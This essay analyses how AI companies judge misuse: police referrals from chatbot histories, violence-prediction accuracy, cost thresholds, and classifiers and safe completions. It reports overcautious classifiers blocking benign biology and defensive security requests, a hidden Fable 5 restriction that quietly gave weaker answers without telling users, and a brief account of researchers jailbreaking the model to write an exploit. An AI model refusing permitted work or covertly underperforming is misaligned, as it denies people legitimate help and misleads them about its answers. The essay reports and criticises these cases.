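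Knowing the outcome also changes how people interpret the evidence. Fischhoff (1975) had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how it had supposedly ended rated that ending as more likely, given the facts in the passage, than those who weren't told any ending. Anyone who reads the June 2025 conversations today also knows what happened afterward, which makes a violent scene look like a rehearsal even though it resembled thousands of others when it was written.

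For the same reason, OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account is weak evidence that the new criteria are better. The people who made that judgement knew about the attack. A fairer test would mix the file with several hundred others from banned accounts, remove anything that identifies the attacker, and give them all to reviewers who don't know which file is the attacker's. The new criteria would look impressive if the reviewers referred this account and 5 others, but not if they referred it and 400 others, because that would be almost every account in the test.

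### Two threats in Florida

Explicit statements are easier to act on. Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. She had broken up with him by phone in March 2026 because she feared how he would react in person. She tried to block him, but he kept calling and texting from temporary numbers. He wrote to ChatGPT that he would wait with flowers in the car park of her gym, and that if she turned him down he would shoot her and then himself. The fullest account is *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网.

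ChatGPT's automated safeguards flagged the conversations, and OpenAI's reviewers reported them to the FBI, which passed them to the county sheriff. Detectives compared the chats with texts Zhou had sent the woman. They found the same pattern of behaviour in both, concluded that the threat was credible, and arrested him on 29 May.

Prosecutors charged him with stalking, making a written or electronic threat to kill or injure, and using a communication device to commit a felony. He pleaded guilty to all three in August. CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026), a news-agency story based on court documents, also reports the plea deal. The judge withheld adjudication, accepting the plea without entering a formal conviction, and imposed eight years of probation, the first two with an ankle monitor.

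The plea establishes that Zhou stalked and threatened the woman. It doesn't establish that he would have killed her, and the charges didn't include attempted murder. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he told ChatGPT he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun. His lawyer later said that he owned no guns. If the lawyer is right, a reviewer who believed Zhou's claim would have overestimated his ability to carry out the plan.

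Still, this is a strong case for reading account histories. Zhou named a victim, a place, a method and a deadline, and he told ChatGPT that the woman didn't know about the threats, so she could not have reported them herself. OpenAI only had to be sure enough of his intent to contact the police, who could check his words against evidence that the company didn't have.

In a second Florida case, a woman allegedly told Claude about a plan to "shoot up" a sheriff's office, according to local reporting relayed in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). Anthropic's monitoring software flagged the chats, an employee read them, and the company judged the threat credible and told the police. Prosecutors charged the woman with making a written threat of violence, a serious felony in Florida.

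No court had made any findings about her when the story appeared in October 2026. According to the sheriff, she admitted using Claude like a "diary". People write real plans in diaries, but also things they would never do. She is charged with making a threat, so a conviction alone wouldn't show that she was going to carry it out.

### More than 200 referrals

Individual cases like these are weak evidence of how often referrals are justified, because we mostly hear about the ones that end in an arrest. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, or more than two a day. It said they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots".

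Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the announcement does not name the countries or agencies involved, separate threats to particular people from broader plots, or give the number of arrests or charges. The announcement also omits the number of users or conversations from which the referrals came and any figure for earlier quarters. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the more flexible criteria changed its behaviour.

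O'Leary's letter refers to hundreds of millions of users. If ChatGPT had 500 million, 200 referrals in three months would be one for every 2.5 million users. Referrals are therefore very rare, but they could still be inaccurate. The 200 might include nearly everyone who was about to attack someone, or they might be mostly people venting, while the real attackers went unnoticed.

OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other, as Rijo describes it, is about a Brazilian farmer, aged 36, who allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about how he would kill his son, who was eight, and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic tag and ordered to stay away from his son.

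His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could change what his messages mean. "Yes, with the shotgun" could be an answer to a question about how a character in a story should die, or about what the man was going to do that night. OpenAI may well have prevented a murder, but the arrest doesn't show that it did.

OpenAI publishes more detailed counts of other things. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations in the first half of 2026, 28 emergency requests, and 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation. OpenAI has also promised a safety report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI has said the report will include relevant data, but not which data.

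The number of arrests would be a poor measure of success even if OpenAI published it, because the police might arrest someone who was never dangerous, or calm down someone who was and leave without arresting him. It would be more useful to know how often the police found evidence beyond the chats, such as a weapon or messages to the intended victim, how often they looked and found nothing, and how often OpenAI never heard back. These figures would still cover only the people OpenAI referred to the police. To estimate how many dangerous users it missed, OpenAI would also have to find out what happened to users whose cases its reviewers closed without a referral.

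### How well do people predict violence?

Psychiatrists and prison services have had to predict violence for decades, usually with far more information than a chatbot company has. Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993), in *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others*, compared 357 psychiatric emergency patients whom clinicians expected to become violent with 357 similar patients who had caused no such concern. Over the next six months, 53% of the first group and 36% of the second were violent. The clinicians' predictions were better than chance overall, but no better than chance for women.

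Structured methods are meant to improve on this. An actuarial tool adds up fixed factors, such as age and previous violence, and converts the total into a level of risk. In structured professional judgement, assessors go through a standard list of factors but judge the overall risk themselves. OpenAI's third stage uses structured criteria and expert advice, so it sounds more like structured professional judgement.

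*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found formulas only about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians. The two did about equally well in many of the studies, and clinicians did substantially better in a small minority.

In the *BMJ*, Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) pooled studies of risk assessment tools, covering 73 samples and more than 24,000 people. The tools designed to predict violence typically gave a violent person a higher score than a non-violent one about 72% of the time. In the median sample, 41% of the people rated as moderate or high risk went on to commit a violent offence, while 91% of those rated as low risk did not. The tools were therefore better at identifying people who would not be violent than people who would.

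These tools had a sensitivity of about 92% and a false-positive rate of about 64%, so a high rating has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. A high rating can still be useful in a prison, where violence is common. The table applies the same rates to 10,000 imaginary users whose accounts have reached human reviewers. Ten of these users will seriously attack someone.

| Rating | Will attack | Won't attack | Share who will attack |
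|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moderate or high risk | 9 | 6,394 | 0.14% |
| Low risk | 1 | 3,596 | 0.03% |
| All users | 10 | 9,990 | 0.10% |

The tool would let reviewers set aside more than a third of the accounts while missing one attacker, which might be worthwhile if someone would otherwise have to read them all. Its results would be far too weak to justify sending the police to the other 6,403.

OpenAI's reviewers might do better or worse than this. Prison and hospital assessors usually know about past violence, drug use and mental illness, and they can often interview the person. A reviewer at OpenAI might know none of this, but may have two months of a user's private thoughts, which few psychiatrists get to read. Nobody has published a test of how well people predict violence from chatbot histories.

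Threat assessment has a different aim. Its practitioners start with someone who has already caused concern, look for signs that the person is moving towards an attack, and try to change the situation, for example by arranging treatment or removing access to weapons. They may be right to act on signs like leakage even when most people who show them would never attack. But as with bans, when no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the intervention prevented one.

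### Should companies have to report threats?

According to Van Dort, OpenAI didn't break Canadian law when it didn't report the Tumbler Ridge account to the authorities, and it wouldn't have broken American law either. Both countries allow companies to report an emergency but don't require them to. Van Dort argues that this leaves the public dependent on each company's discretion and leaves companies without clear rules.

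Van Dort takes American child-protection law as a model. A provider that knows of child sexual exploitation on its service must report it to a central tipline, which forwards the report to the police. The largest providers can be fined up to $850,000 for failing to report, but the law doesn't require them to search for such material. For violent threats, Van Dort proposes that companies send what their algorithms flag to a similar tipline, where independent experts would decide whether to involve the police.

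This approach has several advantages. The experts would have no commercial interest in the answer and could apply the same standard to every company. They could also collect outcomes from all the companies, which would improve the criteria more than having each company learn only from its own worst mistake.

Threats differ from child abuse images in ways that weaken the comparison. An abuse image is illegal whoever sends it, and software can often recognise a known one from its digital fingerprint. A threat has to be interpreted, and what matters most is whether the person will go on to act on it. If companies forwarded everything their classifiers flagged, the tipline's experts would also have to review all the false positives. Fining companies for reporting too little, with no penalty for reporting too much, would encourage them to send even more. If the duty applied only once a company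 knew of a threat, a company could avoid it by not looking. Van Dort accepts that a mandatory duty might not have resolved a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the danger wasn't clearly imminent.

Therapists in some American states already have a similar duty. In 1969 a patient at the University of California, Berkeley, told his therapist that he planned to kill a woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the police but not Tarasoff, and the patient killed her. As 虎嗅网 recounts, California's highest court decided that a therapist with good reason to think a patient will seriously harm an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person, even if this means breaking confidentiality. The case supports a duty to act, but the police already knew about the threat, so it also suggests that referring a threat to them may not be enough to protect the victim.

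The main objection to the Tarasoff duty is that people may stop confiding in therapists who might report them. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states over time and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims increased homicides by about 5%. If this is right, the laws caused more deaths than they prevented. But murder rates change for many reasons, and the study couldn't observe whether patients confided less, so the estimate is a reason to take the objection seriously but not a reliable measure of the effect.

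The same could happen with chatbots. Many people use them to talk about anger and despair that they hide from everyone they know. A man frightened by his thoughts about his ex-wife might tell a chatbot, and it might persuade him to see a doctor. If he expects it to report him to the police, he may tell nobody. 虎嗅网 notes that OpenAI doesn't currently report users' threats of self-harm to the police, out of respect for their privacy, and directs them to crisis lines. But someone in a crisis may threaten to harm both himself and his family in the same message.

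A referral can also cause harm directly. The technology site Futurism asks how OpenAI would stop someone from posing as an enemy and typing violent threats to send armed police to that person's home, a crime known as swatting. It also reports readers' fears that officers with little training in calming people down will make a mental-health crisis worse. Van Dort thinks expert screening would reduce this danger but not remove it.

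### EU limits on predicting crime

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store what their users post, to inform the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Van Dort cites this as a precedent for mandatory reporting. It is less clear how far the duty covers private conversations with a chatbot, although OpenAI publishes annual transparency reports under the Act.

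Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned the use of AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling or personality traits. Profiling here means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their behaviour. The Act's preamble says that characteristics such as nationality, debt and type of car are not enough by themselves. The ban doesn't cover AI that helps a person assess whether someone is involved in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

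OpenAI's process probably falls outside the ban. Its staff read what a user wrote, and a message threatening to kill a named woman is a verifiable fact that may be evidence of a crime. The European Commission's guidelines also treat the ban as aimed mainly at the police and those who act for them, not at companies protecting their own services. But the guidelines extend it to companies that must assess people's risk of offending to meet a legal obligation, so a duty to look for dangerous users could make the ban apply to a chatbot company.

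The company would then have to be careful about what it based its predictions on. A classifier might learn that young men who chat late at night about loneliness and guns are slightly more likely than others to become violent. Sending the police a list of the highest-scoring users before anyone had read their chats would come very close to what the Act forbids.

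## What do false positives cost, and where should the threshold lie?

The more harshly a company responds to a flag, the surer it should be that the flag is correct. Decision theory gives a simple rule for how sure it should be.

Let p be the probability that a user means harm. If the company acts, there is a 1 − p chance that the user is innocent, and that mistake has a cost, C_false. If the company does nothing, there is a chance p that it has let a harmful user carry on, which costs C_miss. The expected costs are:

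acting: (1 − p) × C_false

doing nothing: p × C_miss

Acting is better when its expected cost is lower. Solving for p gives the threshold:

act when p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold is a 50% probability of harmful intent if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad.

C_miss is the harm the action would have prevented, so it depends on both the action and the crime. This table uses invented harm values, in arbitrary units, for a user who may want to spy on an ex-partner's phone.

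| Action | C_false | C_miss | Threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer from a weaker model | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Account ban | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| Police report | 2,000 | 400 | 83% |

In the earlier invented example, 5% of the people who asked how to get into a locked phone meant harm, as did 80% of those who asked about an ex's phone "without her noticing". A 5% probability justifies only the weaker model. An 80% probability is enough for a ban but not for a police report.

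The threshold is lower when the potential harm is more serious. If the user had threatened to kill his ex-partner, and a police visit would prevent harm worth 20,000 units, the threshold for reporting him would fall from 83% to 9%. OpenAI could therefore be right to refer people to the police even if most of them would never have attacked anyone.

Having a milder response available raises the threshold for a harsher one. The 33% in the table is the threshold for a ban when the only alternative is doing nothing. If the company could send the user to a weaker model instead, a ban would be the better choice only above about 49%.

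The rule applies to each user separately, so a company can be well above 33% on average and still ban users it shouldn't. Suppose 70% of all the users it bans mean harm, but only 10% of those just above its cut-off do. Banning the users just above the cut-off is a mistake. The rule also requires an accurate probability, so a score of 0.8 can be used as p only if about 80% of the users with that score mean harm.

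### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic chose a very low threshold when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which the company gave only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic considered Fable 5 fit for the public because of its safeguards, which included classifiers. When a classifier fired, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

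Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Its tests had found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". Anthropic also argued that such a person can pass for an ordinary researcher, because the work is often the same. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxic parts of snake venom. A more precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer, and the company preferred not to delay the model for everyone else.

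Users soon found that harmless requests could trigger the safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. Silicon Canals complained that a model marketed for scientific research couldn't explain what a prion is without switching to the weaker one. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes harmless requests that tripped the safeguards and sessions that stopped mid-task. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

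In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous tester measured false positives using 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark, 15 in each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---:|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
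| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. With so few questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance, but the classifier clearly failed to separate coursework from dangerous research.

Anthropic's statement that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions is consistent with these results, because that figure is an average over all users. If 3% of sessions were about biology and all of them triggered a fallback, along with 1% of the rest, the average would be about 4%. Professional evaluators, who ask more technical questions than most people, triggered the safeguards more often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in one broad index and refusals on about 35% of tasks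 in a test of long, complex jobs. Another evaluator, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

How much a false positive harms the user depends on what they get instead of the blocked answer. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and at 56% when every block counted as a failure. People who used Anthropic's own apps got this fallback automatically, but developers who connected their software to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they had switched the fallback on. The anonymous tester warned that one wrongful refusal could halt a job shared by several AI agents, which would do much more harm than a slightly worse answer.

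In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", its rules for what to allow and what to block. It added detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. If the tests resembled ordinary use, most of the biology requests blocked at launch were ones Anthropic was willing to answer two months later. Requests about virology and other dual-use subjects still triggered a fallback, by then to the newer Opus 5.

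The 85% figure measures fallbacks, so it doesn't show how well the new classifier catches dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no rate.

### What the safety margin buys

Fable 5's cyber classifiers were less sweeping, but their safety margin also blocked harmless requests. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). It aims to allow benign uses, such as debugging. The fourth group, low-risk dual use, includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them, and these blocks make up much of the safety margin.

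A wide margin means a low threshold, which the rule recommends when misses do a lot of harm. A margin also helps against attackers who reword their requests until something works. The rule omits this benefit because it treats each request separately. If a classifier blocked only the clearly dangerous requests, a small disguise would be enough to get one through. With a margin, the same disguise may get the attacker only an answer that was nearly harmless anyway.

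According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers got past the safeguards within days of the launch and had Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded on 12 June with export controls on both new models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. It then checked whether other models could produce the same exploit. Every model it tested could, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable.

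An attacker therefore gained almost nothing from the technique, so C_miss for it was close to zero. Anthropic still trained its new classifier to block it. It did so while the export controls were in force, so getting its models back may have mattered more than the technique itself. False alarms increased in routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, the security expert Katie Moussouris objects that this "is the daily work of defense".

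Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a better classifier can reduce both. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater cyber abilities. The updated safeguards still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they triggered more readily than those on Opus 5.

### Does the risk of catastrophe settle it?

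Anthropic mainly argues that many false positives are worth accepting in biology because misuse could be catastrophic. Applied crudely, this argument leads to a threshold that is too low. If a false positive costs a user $1 worth of time and an engineered epidemic would cost $100 billion, the threshold is about a 1 in 100 billion chance that a request leads to an epidemic. Almost any request, including one for a soup recipe, would exceed that.

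Comparing the two costs requires estimating how likely a block is to prevent the epidemic. A block would prevent it only if several things were true. The figures below are invented.

| Condition | Chance |
|---|---:|
| The person asking a biology question wants to make a weapon | 1 in 100,000 |
| With Fable 5's help, that person would succeed | 1 in 1,000 |
| Without it, they would fail | 1 in 10 |
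| The block really does deny them the help | 1 in 2 |

Each chance is conditional on the ones above it, so multiplying them together gives 1 in 2 billion. Each block then prevents $50 of expected harm, which easily justifies $1 of annoyance. But if two of the four figures are ten times too high, the benefit falls to 50 cents and the block is no longer worthwhile, and nobody has measured any of the figures well enough to rule that out.

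The first figure is presumably above zero. Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, and Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* covers suspected cases on Anthropic's own service. The second and third figures tend to move in opposite directions. A lone amateur needs a chatbot's help more than a state laboratory with trained staff does, but is more likely to fail even with it.

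The third figure depends on the attacker's alternatives, and the case that attackers lack them is stronger for biology than for computer security. Anthropic says its tests found that Fable 5's help with biology was unavailable elsewhere. In security, an open letter signed by dozens of experts and quoted by CyberScoop says models of this class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) describes a group that matched Fable's performance by combining several cheaper models. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, another security expert, also thought other companies' models could find the flaws in Amazon's report. These judgements concern particular tasks, and Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting flaws than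 any other model.

Alternatives also improve with time. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before anyone else could find it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A safety margin that made sense at launch can become pointless within months as other models catch up, even if the model it applies to hasn't changed.

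The $1 figure is questionable too. A student whose question about natural selection is answered by Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 is only annoyed, but a drug developer could lose much more. Anthropic reports that its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and the company regards biology and medicine as AI's greatest opportunity. If safeguards delay a treatment that would have saved thousands of lives, the deaths caused by the delay belong in C_false, even though nobody will be able to trace them to a blocked query.

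Anthropic's best reply is that biologists were no worse off than before. They still had Opus 4.8, and without the broad classifier everyone would have waited weeks or months longer for Fable 5. This is persuasive for a short period if the company was working on a narrower classifier, as the August update suggests. It is less persuasive for security staff if the attackers they face have switched to better tools.

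Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development. A pause causes no false positives, but everyone has to wait, including people whose requests no classifier would have blocked.

### Who bears the errors

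The users harmed by a low threshold are mostly those whose honest work looks like an attack. In the cyber defence competition described earlier, the models refused defenders most often on requests for help making systems more secure. Companies can exempt vetted professionals, but Moussouris expects that most organisations that need AI's help will never qualify for access to Mythos. For example, a hospital with one overworked technician is a tempting target for ransomware but is unlikely to qualify for a special access scheme.

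People who write about violence they have suffered face a similar problem. A woman drafting a statement for a court may have to describe what her stepfather did to her in the same words an abuser would use. A refusal wastes her time and may also feel like an accusation. An estimate of the harm from false positives would miss this if it were based on the average user.

Dialect can raise a classifier's error rate even when the subject is harmless. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed this for an earlier kind of classifier in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. In several widely used collections of tweets, they found that tweets with features of African American English tended to be rated more toxic. Classifiers trained on those ratings were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet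 offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

Those classifiers judged offensiveness in tweets and were much simpler than the language models that now screen prompts, so the factor of two may not apply to misuse classifiers. But the bias came from the labels, and a stronger model can learn that bias more accurately. Oesterling and colleagues found that recent safety labels also vary with who does the labelling.

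An overall false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 3% of harmless users who write in a certain dialect and 0.9% of other harmless users. If the dialect group makes up 5% of harmless users, the overall rate is about 1%, close to the rate for everyone else.

The gap also makes the cost rule unreliable. If a classifier gives dialect speakers a score of 40% when their true probability of meaning harm is 10%, a company with a threshold of 33% will ban them on evidence it would consider far too weak for anyone else. Raising the threshold for everybody would reduce these bans but let more dangerous users through. It would be better to find the true probability behind each score for each group and correct the scores to match, but the company would first have to know which users belong to which group, and many users would rather not be sorted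 by dialect.

### How people react to refusals

A company can also make each false positive cheaper. With the weaker model in the first table, halving C_false would lower the threshold from 2% to 1%, so the company could afford to be more cautious. The study by Zheng and colleagues tested whether the form of a refusal makes such a difference. They recruited 480 people in the United States, each of whom read eight exchanges with a chatbot, making 3,840 ratings in all. Before each exchange, participants read a motive to adopt, harmless in four cases and harmful in the other four. The reply took one of five forms:

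- a flat refusal;
- a refusal with a reason;
- a refusal that offered related, safer information;
- partial compliance, which stayed on the subject but gave only general information and never said that it was holding anything back;
- a full answer.

Participants then rated the reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again. They liked full answers best and flat refusals least. Partial compliance lowered the positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The match between the reply and participants' expectations explained more of the variation in ratings than any other factor, while the motive they had adopted explained almost none.

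Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on writing better refusals instead of detecting intent. Their results support improving refusals more strongly than they support setting aside intent detection. People playing malicious users also preferred to get what they asked for, so a company can't use satisfaction to decide whom to refuse. The researchers acknowledge that accurate detection of intent would still help direct refusals at the right people.

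Participants preferred partial compliance, but developers had not adopted it. When the researchers gave questions to nine language models, the models used it less often than the other kinds of refusal. Reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked it last.

The participants were playing roles, and the researchers couldn't confirm that they stayed in character. Each exchange was a single question with a prewritten reply, so no participant lost work to a refusal or had a real secret to protect.

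The Fable 5 launch gives another reason for caution about partial compliance. Besides the model's visible fallbacks, Anthropic had built in a hidden restriction. When Fable 5 detected certain requests about developing advanced language models, it gave a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, but researchers were furious. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "appalling". Anthropic apologised within two days of the launch and made the restriction visible.

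*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, with very few false positives. But each hidden error does more harm, because someone who sees a refusal can rephrase the question or try another model, while someone who gets a quietly weakened answer may rely on it. The people in Zheng and colleagues' study rated vague replies without having to rely on them, so their ratings can't reflect that harm.

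## Can misuse be limited without judging intent?

An AI company may be able to limit misuse even when it can't tell whether a request comes from a phone's owner or a stalker. It could refuse certain tasks to everyone, leave the dangerous parts out of its answers, or give the riskiest help only to people whose identity and job it has checked. AI companies already do all of these, usually alongside classifiers. Each measure reduces the need to guess what users want but doesn't eliminate it.

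### Sorting requests by task

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into its four categories mainly by what the task involves and how much harm it could do.

| Category | What puts a task there | Example | Aim for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | High potential for harm, and little value to defenders or plainly criminal | Sabotaging a water supply | Block |
| High-risk dual use | High potential for harm, but security professionals do it routinely | Breaking into a system to test it | Block for now |
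| Low-risk dual use | More common in defence than in attack | Testing an encryption protocol | Allow many requests |
| Benign use | Little or no chance of abuse | Installing security updates | Allow |

The prohibited list includes stalkerware, software for secretly spying on someone's phone. A stalker and a researcher who studies stalkerware would both get a refusal if they asked for help writing it. The refusal may inconvenience the researcher, but it doesn't depend on suspecting them of anything.

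Labels for tasks are also easier to check than labels for intent. Annotators can usually tell from a request whether someone wants help writing spyware, but they can't tell why the person wants it.

Some categories still depend on facts that a request may not contain. For example, Anthropic prohibits moving stolen data off its owner's devices. A thief can copy the same files with the same commands as an employee making a backup, so a classifier has to work out whether the data are stolen. Anthropic also wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models would miss, while letting it find flaws that those models would catch. A request to check a program can look the same in both cases, because nobody knows which flaws it has until the search is done.

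Categories designed around one kind of harm can miss another. Anthropic counts identifying people from open sources as low-risk, which may be reasonable for a security team investigating an attack, but a stalker looking for his ex-partner's new address needs the same help. Anthropic's other safeguards might catch him, since these categories apply only to its cyber classifiers.

Sorting by task works worst for high-risk dual-use requests, where Anthropic says only the tester's identity and authorisation separate legitimate work from a crime. The company expected to block such requests on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors". Blocking them all means Anthropic doesn't have to judge each tester, but legitimate testers are refused too.

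Authorisation differs from good intent. A hobbyist who breaks into a hospital's network to warn it about a flaw may mean well but have no permission, while a tester with a signed contract may plan to sell what he finds. Authorisation is easier to check than motive because someone can inspect the contract.

### Limiting what the answer contains

OpenAI's safe completions, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, start from the answer instead of the user. Yuan and colleagues explain that OpenAI had trained earlier models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the intent that a prompt seemed to show. The newer training begins with examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that offers something else. In the next stage the model practises on prompts, and two other models score each of its answers from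 0 to 1. One scores helpfulness (h) and the other scores safety (s), meaning how well the answer follows OpenAI's policy. The reward is the product of the two:

r = h × s

The following scores are invented, for four possible answers to a request for dangerous instructions.

| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General explanation that includes some risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
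| Safe general explanation with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Because the scores are multiplied, an answer with a safety score of 0 gets a total of 0, however helpful it is. If they were added, the full instructions would score almost as high as the bare refusal. Multiplying also gives the bare refusal a low total, which encourages the model to look for something safe to offer.

The two fireworks prompts described earlier show the problem that OpenAI wanted to solve. The older model, o3, answered one as a technical calculation and refused the other as a request for weapon instructions. GPT-5 withheld the technical details when given the prompt that o3 had answered. It directed the user to professional standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft questions for a supplier. A licensed technician would find this less convenient than o3's answer, but could still get the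 information from the manufacturer.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, meant to differ only in their safety training. They gave both versions the roughly 9,000 ChatGPT prompts described earlier. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. Among answers the graders considered safe, it was also more helpful, by over a point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts. An answer can score higher on that scale without helping anyone commit a crime, because a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2, and a suitable alternative can score 3.

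A language model graded the answers in that test, but human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy largely agreed with the model. They compared the two versions' answers to prompts about illicit behaviour, drawn from a sample of 2,000. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other version's. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%, with the rest tied.

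But the safe-completion version was slightly less safe than the refusal version on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less serious. An answer meant to be useful has more chances to reveal something dangerous than a one-sentence refusal does.

The finished models differed more. GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 was also more capable and trained on different data, so these differences can't all be attributed to the new safety training.

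Safe completions are a good way to handle two users who send the same text. The company doesn't have to distinguish the owner of a locked phone from the stalker if it can find an answer that is safe to give both of them. For instance, a chatbot could explain how to erase the phone and restore it from a backup, which would let the owner use it again but delete the messages the stalker wants to read.

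This approach only works if there is an answer that helps legitimate users without helping criminals. A penetration tester who needs a working exploit gets little from a general account of how exploits work, and the details that would help the tester would also help a criminal.

The user's purpose still affects the answer. OpenAI's policy requires the model to refuse someone who states a clear wish to harm, even when the information is general enough that anyone else could have it. The two scoring models see the prompt as well as the answer, so the way a user phrases a request could also influence what the model learns to do.

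### How well do models limit their answers?

The July 2026 benchmark by Uppaal and colleagues tests whether models adjust their help as the apparent purpose changes. Each of its 115 tasks has three matched versions, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version that keep its meaning and ambiguity, for a total of 805 prompts.

They tested 20 models from several companies. On average, a model answered all five dual-use wordings safely in 53% of the sets and all five unsafely in 21%. In the remaining 25%, small changes in wording decided whether the user got a safe or an unsafe answer, much as phrasing did for o3 and the fireworks. Many of these models came from companies other than OpenAI, so this isn't a direct test of OpenAI's method.

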